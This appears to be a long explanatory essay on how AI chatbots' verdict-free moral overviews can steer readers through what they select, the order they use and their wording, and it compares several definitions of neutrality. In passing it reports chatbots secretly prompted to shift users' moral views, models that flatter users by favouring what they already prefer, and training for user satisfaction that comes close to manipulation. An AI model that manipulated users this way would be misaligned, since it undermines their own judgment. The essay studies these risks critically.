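# How AI moral overviews influence readers through selection, order and wording

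## What a moral overview is and how it can influence a reader without a verdict

A moral overview is an answer to a moral question that sets out considerations without giving a verdict, meaning an explicit statement of which option is right or better. A consideration is a reason for or against an option, such as a promise, a risk of injury or the burden on a sister. Ethics textbooks and hospital leaflets have long contained such overviews, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now write a new one for each question.

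An overview can influence its reader even without a verdict. Any text of a few hundred words includes some considerations and leaves out others, puts one first, and describes each in particular words. When those choices systematically favour one option, the overview has a slant, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Overviews and verdicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) sorts chatbot replies to personal dilemmas under five labels. Four are for replies that blame the narrator, the other party, both or nobody. The fifth is for replies that offer only advice or a summary "without any moral judgment". A reply that sides with the narrator, even gently, gets a blame label. But the rubric doesn't distinguish between replies under the fifth label that lean in opposite directions.

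*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes the opposite extreme from an overview. In some of these conversations, which ran from ten to more than 200 exchanges, the AI acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating and careers, often using "should" and "must". Users replied with "you're right" and "I'll do it".

By contrast, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, directs the assistant to help users without making decisions for them. Its sample answer to someone wondering whether to break up with a partner begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". In another sample answer, to a user who asks whether to buy a certain company's stock, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, then adds that most people do better with broad index funds. It never tells the user not to buy, but few users would miss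 the hint. OpenAI's rules also forbid steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. That leaves open what a neutral selection would be.

Laying out the trade-off does seem to be what current models do unprompted. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 20 choices that turn on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. When the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral, the models picked an option without laying out the trade-off in 0–3% of answers. (An answer that laid out the trade-off and then recommended something would not count here, so the figure covers bare verdicts only.)

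### One question, two overviews

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, argue that people are far more likely to ask a chatbot about obligations to family than about trolley problems, the stock puzzles about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In an invented example of a family question, Ruth's father is 82, has dementia and lives with her. Four years ago, soon after the diagnosis, he asked her to promise that she would never move him into a care home, and she promised. Twice this winter he has walked out of the house at night. Ruth sleeps badly. A care home nearby has a free place, and she asks an AI whether she should move him.

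Here is one answer, Overview A:

> Families in your position weigh several things. Your father has gone out alone at night twice this winter, and a home with night staff would have someone awake to stop him. Trained carers could help him with washing, meals and medicines as his needs grow. Your own health counts as well, because people who look after a parent with dementia often become exhausted and make mistakes. You would have time to visit him as his daughter. You made your promise before either of you knew how the illness would go, and many people think a promise weakens when circumstances change that much. Some relatives do feel guilty after a move. Only you and your family can decide.

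And here is Overview B:

> Families in your position weigh several things. Your father asked for this promise while he could still understand what he was asking, and you gave it. Many people think such a promise is more binding once the other person can no longer speak up for himself. Familiar rooms and faces help many people with dementia feel secure, and a move can leave them confused and distressed. Door alarms, night sitters and short respite stays let some families continue care at home for longer. Putting a parent in a home is also hard to undo. Care homes do have staff on duty at night, and looking after someone at home is tiring. Only you and your family can decide.

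Both texts are consistent with the facts Ruth gave, and neither contains a verdict. Overview A should leave a reader leaning towards the move and Overview B towards keeping him at home, because they were written to do so. Nobody has tested them on readers, and a test might find a smaller difference than you would expect from reading them.

The overviews differ first in selection. Overview A leaves out door alarms, night sitters and respite stays, which leaves Ruth to choose between moving her father and carrying on exactly as before. It also omits the distress a move can cause. Overview B omits the two night walks, the most alarming fact in her message, and reduces her exhaustion to the word "tiring". These omissions are not equally harmful. Ruth already knows about the night walks, but if she has never heard of respite stays, she can't notice that they are missing. Cahyono gives a starker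 example from a household with a generator and an attached garage. The user asked where to put the generator out of the rain, and a model replied "Under an eave or awning." A fact-checker would pass that answer, although it omits the carbon monoxide warning.

The order differs too. Both overviews have eight sentences. Overview A mentions the night walks in the second sentence and the promise in the sixth, while Overview B starts with the promise and doesn't mention the night staff until the seventh.

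The two texts also differ in wording. One describes the building as "a home with night staff", and the other as the place for "putting a parent". In one, Ruth made her promise "before either of you knew how the illness would go", while in the other her father asked for it "while he could still understand what he was asking". Both phrases accurately describe the same afternoon.

Ruth still defers to the overview in part, even though it gives no verdict, because she trusts that the reasons it selects are the ones that matter. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser, or believing something because the adviser said it, from weighing the adviser's reasons for oneself. They think weighing reasons is a much better way to change one's mind about morality. An overview may seem to leave readers only this better way, since it has no verdict to defer to, but Ruth can weigh only the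 reasons it shows her.

### Framing, order, choice architecture and effect size

Psychologists call it framing when describing a choice differently changes what people choose. The two main kinds of framing raise different worries.

Valence framing describes the same outcome in positive or negative terms. In the classic demonstration, a treatment for 600 patients is described either as saving 200 or as letting 400 die. For Ruth, "seven in ten residents settle within three months" and "three in ten have still not settled after three months" would report the same invented statistic. Since the two sentences carry the same information, a reader who leans one way after the first and the other way after the second is inconsistent.

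Emphasis framing makes some true considerations prominent and leaves others in the background, as when an overview spends four sentences on night safety and half a sentence on the promise. A reader who changes her mind after reading an overview with a different emphasis may have made no mistake, because the two texts gave her different things to think about. That makes it harder to say when emphasis has gone wrong. Emphasis framing also does not always work. The political scientists Chong and Druckman, whose theory *Lost Before Translation* (2026) uses to build its test texts, hold that a frame is strong when its considerations come readily to mind and also strike people as relevant. Frames that lacked either quality moved opinion much less, even when length, source and number of exposures were equal. On that account, night safety would be a strong frame for Ruth, while the pay of care workers,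 although a real moral consideration, would probably be a weak one.

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which material is presented. Ruth would show one if she leaned differently after reading Overview B with its middle sentences in reverse order. Primacy is the extra influence of what comes first, as when reading about the promise early makes everything after it sound like an excuse. Recency is the extra influence of what comes last, so Ruth might still be thinking about the sentence on guilt when she puts down her phone.

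Choice architecture is the way someone arranges and presents options to a person choosing. An overview that offers two options (move him, or keep him at home) has a different architecture from one that adds a month's trial stay. In shops and on websites, a manager or a ranking system usually arranges the options. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), a marketing study, calls language models "emergent choice architects" because they assemble a short list of options while answering, although nobody picked the items. The study covers brands, but a model assembles a list of care options in the same way, and there is likewise no fixed display to inspect.

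Effect size d expresses how far apart two groups are, as the difference between their averages divided by the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

As an invented example, suppose that readers of Overview A rate the move 5.8 on average on a nine-point scale, readers of Overview B rate it 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2 in both groups. The averages then differ by 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.4). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of Overview A favours the move more than a randomly chosen reader of Overview B about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference.

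Published values of d are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people rated minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale, then discussed them with a chatbot secretly prompted to shift their ratings. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, conversations that pushed for leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98. The spreads were 0.69 and 1.01, so the formula above gives a d of about 0.58. The paper reports 0.826, presumably because it measured the same people before and after and used a denominator suited to that design.

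### How many people ask

Teng and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users and that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has more than 150 million. If few people use both, the two together reach more than a billion people a week.

It is harder to establish how many of them ask moral questions. The best count comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics and spirituality were two of the nine topics, but health, careers, relationships and money made up more than three-quarters of the total. These figures probably understate the share of moral questions, because Anthropic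 filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and Ruth's would very likely have gone under health or relationships. Anthropic also left out general questions, such as whether it is ever right to break a promise.

Other figures show a similar pattern, though they measure slightly different things. Non-work messages made up 70% of ChatGPT use in June, up from about half in August 2024, according to OpenAI data that Newsday reported in September 2026. The share of "self-expression" messages, a category that includes relationship advice, had more than doubled to 9%. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes a survey of 2,000 adults in Britain, which found that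 users trusted AI for advice on personal relationships.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. Those who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), mainly because they sought more moral advice in general. Many readers of moral overviews may therefore find a religious consideration an obvious one to include. People's stated reluctance to take moral advice from AI is a poor guide to whether they will use it later. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but that attitudes change once they see how good it can be.

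Scale matters because a chatbot can give the same slant to far more people than a human adviser can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social worker with a slant towards care homes sees 200 families in a year and tips three in every hundred. That makes six families, and a colleague with the opposite slant may offset them. A chatbot with the same slant that answers 100,000 such families tips 3,000, all in one direction. This comparison is a little too simple, since a chatbot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question and with what it has stored about the user. Users also have other sources, and 22% of the people in Anthropic's sample mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or the internet. Anthropic could not tell from its transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

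### Where the evidence comes from

Very little research has tested how AI-written overviews without a verdict affect people facing their own moral decisions. Most evidence comes from moral psychology and from studies of search summaries, product reviews and recommendations, and each kind of evidence needs care when applied to a case like Ruth's.

Product studies are often the cleanest experiments. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomised studies with 529 people that varied only how an AI-written explanation expressed one true fact about a product's sustainability. When the explanation stated the fact plainly, choices stayed at chance. Expressing it through its good consequences, or through what other people do, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice. But a shopper comparing two unfamiliar products has little else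 to go on, whereas Ruth has lived with the illness for four years.

Wording can also fail to influence readers, even where one would most expect an effect. In the first experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms had no detectable effect on how conservative readers perceived the text. Those readers had settled views about the source. Ruth is undecided, which might make her easier to sway.

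Studies in moral psychology come closer to the subject, but they usually don't test an overview without a verdict. Teng and colleagues studied moral judgment using a chatbot instructed to persuade participants, whose average age was 23. Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas and advice that included a recommendation. Participants in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) discussed their own lives, but they also received advice to follow. In most experiments on order, people judge strangers described in a few lines of text and have nothing at stake themselves.

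Experiments could overstate or understate the effect of a tilted paragraph on Ruth. She knows more than an experimental participant and has a stronger motive to think, which should shrink the effect. But she is tired, she may have asked because she could not decide, and no later event will show her plainly that the overview misled her, as a bad purchase would.

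## Deciding what "neutral" should mean

Ruth's Overview A tilts towards the care home and Overview B towards keeping her father with her, so it is tempting to say that a neutral overview lies somewhere in between. But people who write about neutrality mean at least five different things by the word. An overview might count as neutral because it:

- contains no verdict
- mentions every reasonable view
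- earns equal approval from groups who disagree
- treats the two sides alike when someone swaps them
- influences readers only through reasons they could endorse

Each of the five standards lets through different slanted overviews, so anyone who commissions or checks an overview has to choose a standard carefully.

### No verdict

A common rule for neutral overviews is that they must not give a verdict, which anyone can check in a few seconds. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told its assistant to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. Overviews A and B both follow the rule, because it does not restrict selection, order or wording.

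A refusal counts as neutral if neutral means giving no verdict. But if a chatbot tells Ruth that it doesn't discuss family decisions, she will probably go on keeping her father at home until something worse than a night walk happens. OpenAI's 2025 text listed refusing to engage with controversial topics as one way of steering people, alongside concealing relevant facts.

A ban on verdicts is too strict for some questions. Suppose Ruth asks whether she may lock her father in his bedroom from ten at night until seven. A list of points for and against would suggest that the question is open, even though he could not get out in a fire. OpenAI made exceptions for clear cases. Its assistant was to say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and to avoid "false neutrality" where nobody has a valid opposing view, such as on whether tall people may play sports. The locked bedroom falls between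 those cases and the care home. A writer still has to decide which questions should get an overview at all, because the ban doesn't settle that.

### Every reasonable view

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, offer a standard that does constrain selection. They call it Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable on either of two grounds. There may be suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The window for a question x is the set of all its reasonable answers:

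$$W(x) = \{\, y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x \,\}$$

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question and no unreasonable ones.

Sorensen and colleagues describe two more kinds of pluralism, which suit different purposes. A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, so Ruth could ask what a Catholic or a utilitarian would say. A distributional model matches the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of people would move the father (an invented figure), the model would tell about 60 of every 100 families to move him and the rest to keep him at home. That might be useful for simulating a survey, but Ruth would see only one of the two answers.

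To find the window, they suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again to see which groups enough people find reasonable. For Ruth's question, this might produce four answers: move him now, try a month's stay, keep him at home with alarms and a night sitter, or keep him at home because she promised. Overview A fails badly, since it presents only the first. But two extra sentences would repair it:

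> Some families try a month's stay first, or manage at home with alarms and a night sitter. Others think a promise like yours is still binding.

Overview A would now cover the window, but it would still open with the night walks and give most of its length to the care home.

The window also depends on whom the surveyors ask. In a town where most people regard a care home as abandonment, moving him into one might barely count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the window is hard to define and that drawing it badly can lead to false balance. One remedy they propose is to state how much support each answer has. That could introduce its own slant, since hearing what other people do also swayed the shoppers in the sustainability experiments. Telling Ruth that "most families in your position choose a home" could influence her more than any argument in Overview A.

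### Equal approval from opposed groups

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge an answer by how people who disagree with each other rate it. They designed the standard for contested political questions. Divide readers into two groups according to their position on the issue. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two groups' approval of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other pleases one group more and the other group no less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

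$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

They call this the point of maximum equal approval. Here is how it would work for Ruth, with three overviews and invented scores:

| Overview | Approval from people who would move him | Approval from people who would keep him at home | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure (praises the care home) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two-sided (a paragraph for each option) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
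| Shrug ("every family is different") | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A rule based only on the gap would choose the shrug, which has no gap. But both groups prefer the two-sided overview to the shrug, so the shrug is not on the frontier. The brochure is on the frontier because no other overview pleases the people who would move him as much. The two-sided overview has a smaller gap than the brochure, so it is the one to choose.

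Stray and colleagues also tried using the ratio of the two scores instead of the gap, and maximising the approval of the less satisfied group. Both rules would also choose the two-sided overview here. In theory, all three rules agree if the frontier is continuous and some answers favour each side. Moving along the frontier raises one group's approval only by lowering the other's, so the frontier crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, and all three rules choose that point. In practice, researchers can test only a handful of answers, so the rules may disagree.

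The study used 20 issues on which American opinion divides over values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, the researchers found ten real questions on Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the US, who each stated a position on four issues, read one answer per issue without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response".

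Averaged over the 20 issues, approval came out as follows:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Written for the conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |

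A score of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so even the balanced answers earned only mild approval. They were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the 20, compared with 15% for the runner-up. Four of the five defaults leaned liberal on average, though the lean varied by issue. Grok's default resembled the shrug because its approval was almost perfectly even but it reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. All the models scored lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged, which is a bad sign for people like Ruth, who don't phrase their questions the way pollsters do.

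Each side's approval fell surprisingly little, by about 0.06, when it read the balanced answer instead of one written for its own side. There were large exceptions, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to readers disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

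Equal approval doesn't establish that the answer left people's opinions unchanged. Participants gave their positions before reading and afterwards rated only the answer, so the scores don't measure whether anyone's position changed. People can easily approve of an answer that influences them. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Mernyk and colleagues in which people found a nonpartisan AI voter guide trustworthy, and it also affected how they intended to vote. And if neither of Ruth's two camps has heard of respite stays, an overview that omits these stays could score well with both.

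Stray and colleagues don't think influence is bad in itself. An AI that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds, and they think better arguments should persuade. Their idea of neutrality comes from conflict mediation, where it serves to keep both sides' trust. That makes sense for a country arguing about guns, but Ruth is undecided, so an overview that one side dislikes may serve her better.

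It is also unclear who the camps would be in a private dilemma. Stray and colleagues suggest, as one method, grouping the population by opinion and giving a side to every group above a certain size. With 1,000 people and four sides, any 250 who think alike would be guaranteed a side. This is a stricter test than that of Sorensen and colleagues, under which good evidence can make an answer reasonable even if few people hold it. It also leaves out Ruth's father. Other critics object that treating unequal parties as formally equal preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight already helps minorities, that favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. This reply is less convincing in Ruth's house, where nobody disputes who has less power.

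### The same treatment when the sides are swapped

Another standard compares a chatbot's answers to mirror-image questions. OpenAI's 2025 text gave a simple example, in which a proof of the Pythagorean theorem that gets five out of five when the student's name is Mike should also get five when the name is Maria. The equivalent test for Ruth is to change her name to Robert. If Robert's overview dwells on his job and the benefits of professional care while Ruth's dwells on the promise, the chatbot is treating sons and daughters differently.

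Swapping the promise is more revealing. Suppose the father had instead asked Ruth to put him in a home rather than wear herself out, and she now wants to keep him with her. Suppose also that the chatbot tells the original Ruth that a promise weakens when circumstances change, but tells this other Ruth that her father's wishes deserve respect. Each overview might look fair on its own, but together they show a slant towards care homes.

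But the swap doesn't reveal a consistent slant. A chatbot that belittles the promise in both versions passes, although it tilts every such overview towards outcomes and away from obligations. The swap can also miss flattery. If the chatbot always gives more space to the option the user already favours, it treats the two sides symmetrically, but every user comes away more convinced.

The swap also assumes that the options differ only in their labels, but moving Ruth's father is hard to undo, while keeping him at home for another month is not. An overview should mention that the move is hard to undo, and a writer who insists on a matching sentence about keeping him at home will have to invent one.

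### Influence through reasons the reader could endorse

The remaining standard is about how an overview influences its reader. It has to hold up against the argument in *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that influence is unavoidable. In their example, pupils in a school cafeteria tend to take whatever is easiest to see and reach. The manager can arrange the food for the pupils' health, for profit or at random, but she can't avoid arranging it. She can't give pupils what they would have chosen anyway, either, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she might as well help them choose well, as long as she takes nothing off the menu.

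An overview has the same difficulty. It has to put some consideration first, and if Ruth has no settled opinion, even a careful overview has none to leave unchanged.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that something always shapes people's choices, but that this does not make it harmless to shape them deliberately. They think that offering someone reasons respects her control over her own decision, while exploiting her habits of mind does not. Sunstein answered in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that arrangements nobody designed also steer people, so an objection has to concern particular nudges rather than nudging as such.

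Both sides seem to be partly right. The cafeteria argument shows that it is unreasonable to demand an overview with no influence at all. It doesn't excuse Overview A, whose writer could have mentioned respite stays in one sentence. Thaler and Sunstein would not excuse it either, because they adopt John Rawls's publicity principle, under which governments should avoid any nudge that they would be unwilling to defend in public. A writer could defend to Ruth putting the night walks early because they are the most urgent danger, but not leaving out night sitters because she might have chosen one.

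Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a sharper account of what can go wrong in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Persuasion appeals to a person's conscious deliberation, and coercion removes her acceptable alternatives. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone deliberately sways her decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, without her being aware of it or easily able to become aware of it. Ruth is exhausted and afraid of what might happen on the next night walk, and a care-home company that wrote Overview A to exploit these weaknesses would be manipulating her.

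Critics have raised two objections to this account. The first is that some manipulation is open. If Ruth's brother says "After everything Dad did for you", she knows exactly what he is doing, and it may work anyway. The second objection matters more for chatbots. A slant that emerges from training has no intention behind it, so on this account it can't be manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk argued in 2022 that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless", meaning that the influencer doesn't care whether the influence reveals reasons to the person. On his view, a company that trains a chatbot to keep users satisfied, and never checks whether its overviews help them see their reasons, comes much closer to manipulation.

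The standard of endorsable reasons takes something from both accounts. Ruth would be content to find out afterwards that learning night sitters exist had tipped her decision. She would probably feel that the overview had bypassed her judgment if what tipped her was the phrase "putting a parent in a home", or the promise being listed sixth rather than second.

Even this standard has a gap, since Ruth could endorse every reason in Overview A. Her father did go out at night, and she is exhausted. The slant comes from the reasons the overview leaves out, so the writer also has to ask whether she would accept each omission once she knew about it. The standard is also hard to apply because readers often don't know what moved them. Stray and colleagues judged that proposals for separating AI persuasion from manipulation are difficult to apply objectively and consistently. They use approval instead,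 expecting people to mark down weak arguments for their own side and tricks used for the other side, but this works only for tricks that people notice.

### When equal treatment misleads

False balance means giving similar treatment to positions that have very different support. The standard example is newspaper coverage of global warming. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined this coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In just over half of the sampled articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural variation, although climate scientists overwhelmingly supported the former.

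Adding numbers may not be enough to correct the impression. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how a panel of experts had divided on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling which questions experts largely agreed on, even though both groups saw the same tallies.

Ruth's overview contains factual claims as well as moral ones, and the factual ones can create false balance. If studies showed that door alarms prevent nine in ten night walks (an invented result), the sentence "Some families find alarms helpful, while others do not" would mislead her, however fair it sounds. The writer should instead give her the evidence and say how strong it is.

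Neutrality is harder to define for moral claims. No panel of experts can settle how much a promise to a man with dementia counts, and Ruth is entitled to decide that for herself, so an overview can give each side a paragraph of equal length without misrepresenting anything. Allocating space by popularity would not help much, because the popularity of a moral view is weak evidence that it is right. In a slave-owning society, a proportional overview of slavery would have given most of its space to slavery's defenders.

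False balance is still possible in ethics. Sorensen and colleagues class an answer as correct, rather than just reasonable, if people can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority across different backgrounds would agree with it. By that definition, "slavery is wrong" is a correct answer today, and an overview that presented two sides would be as misleading as one that presented two sides on the shape of the Earth. The definition ties correctness to present agreement, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks slavery was just as wrong when most people accepted it, but it works reasonably well as a rule for what to print now.

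Stray and colleagues are more willing to include unpopular or even dangerous views. They think that once a view has enough supporters to create a recognisable controversy, suppressing it is likely to do more harm than repeating it, with exceptions such as imminent incitement to violence. They also doubt that facts and values separate cleanly, since people disagree about which sources to believe partly because of their values. They expect equal approval to push answers towards the truth, because readers will disapprove of misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future work. Participants disliked the balanced answers in 4% of cases, against 7% for the defaults, but those who did complained more often of unclear writing and of what they saw as false "both-sides-ism" than those who disliked the defaults.

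### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI's rules combine several of these standards. The October 2025 version required the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each position attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. For a sample question about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the acceptable answer gave reasons for both. OpenAI rejected an answer that listed only the ethical, environmental and social benefits of adoption, partly because its moralising tone might put off people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder.

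Objectivity was only a default, however. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models could override it, and OpenAI acknowledged that users of those products might not know. A chain of care homes could therefore have instructed its chatbot to give every family something like Overview A, within OpenAI's limits on intentional deception. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) promises that in ChatGPT, its own product, OpenAI will never use system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity. The post also explains that only an explicit instruction can change the default, so that a shift in viewpoint stays visible to the user.

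The wording of these rules changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, and it now groups the guidance under five values. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, a goal close to the standard of endorsable reasons.

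林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it has guessed what the user would like. A new subsection covers how a model should use memories and other context to understand people's preferences, and the two instructions could conflict. If ChatGPT remembers that Ruth goes to Mass every week, it may reasonably include a religious consideration, but that fact should not tilt the whole overview. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases.

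In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The section on even-handedness compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, choose neutral words over loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to argue for a position in terms that people who hold it would recognise. Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance where the evidence is clear. Its honesty rules treat selective emphasis as a possible form of deception. They also include a version of the publicity principle, which holds that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

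President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets a narrower rule for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and "ideologically neutral", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its example of a dogma to keep out, a choice that supporters of such programmes would hardly call neutral. If the Department of Veterans Affairs bought a chatbot to advise families like Ruth's, the order would forbid a deliberate partisan slant. It would probably not cover Overview A if the slant were an accident of training, and a preference for care homes is not obviously ideological anyway.

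None of these documents specifies how many sentences Ruth's promise should get. For a private question like hers, endorsable reasons are the best aim, because Ruth needs to decide well and has no opposing camp to reconcile. A writer can't directly observe whether an overview achieves that. Covering every reasonable option is a sensible minimum, since a reader can't consider an option she has never heard of. Swapping the sides and collecting approval from people who disagree can help catch mistakes, but an overview that passes both tests may still favor one side.

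## Choosing the considerations, the people and the options

An overview as short as Ruth's has to leave out some of what bears on moving her father. These omissions do harm mainly because readers usually don't allow for them. Some of the clearest evidence that readers overlook such gaps comes from an experiment about cars that won't start.

### Out of sight, out of mind

A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and the students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each. Other students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably weren't complete, so students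 with a shortened tree should have put the missing causes under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these results for one of the shortened trees:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Shortened tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition | 14% | not shown |
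| Mischief | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

To be consistent with the first group, the second should have given "all other problems" 47%. Only about a sixth of the weight from the omitted causes went there. The rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine because they were still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

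Expertise helped a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience gave "all other problems" 21.5% when 44% would have been consistent, so they recovered about two-fifths of the missing weight. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, although it is hard to be sure with 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

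If Ruth has never heard of night sitters, Overview A puts her in the same position as the students. Adding "there may be other things to consider" would not help much, because it does the same job as "all other problems". The second study suggests that if an overview lists few of the ways a move can go badly, Ruth may think that moves seldom do.

The students may have reasonably assumed that a diagram drawn by someone who knows about cars would show the main causes. Ruth can make the same assumption about a chatbot, which would be sensible if somebody had checked the selection. Moral weights also differ from frequencies because they don't have to add up to 100. The experiment is good evidence that people fail to notice gaps, but weaker evidence about how much leaving out a promise would matter.

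Putting something on the list can distort judgment too. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely whatever the evidence shows. For example, some scientists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, soon regretted it because the public debate lost sight of how hypothetical the risks were. An overview that mentions abuse in care homes without saying how common it is could likewise make abuse seem more likely to Ruth.

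### The arguments people happen to have heard

Readers also bring considerations of their own. The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s to explain why groups often finish a discussion with a more extreme view than their members had at the start. According to the theory, people's opinions depend on the arguments they have come across. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) sets out the reasoning. Each member starts with a sample of the existing arguments and leans the way that sample leans. If most members lean the same way, most of the arguments they can offer each other also point that way, so the discussion pushes them further.

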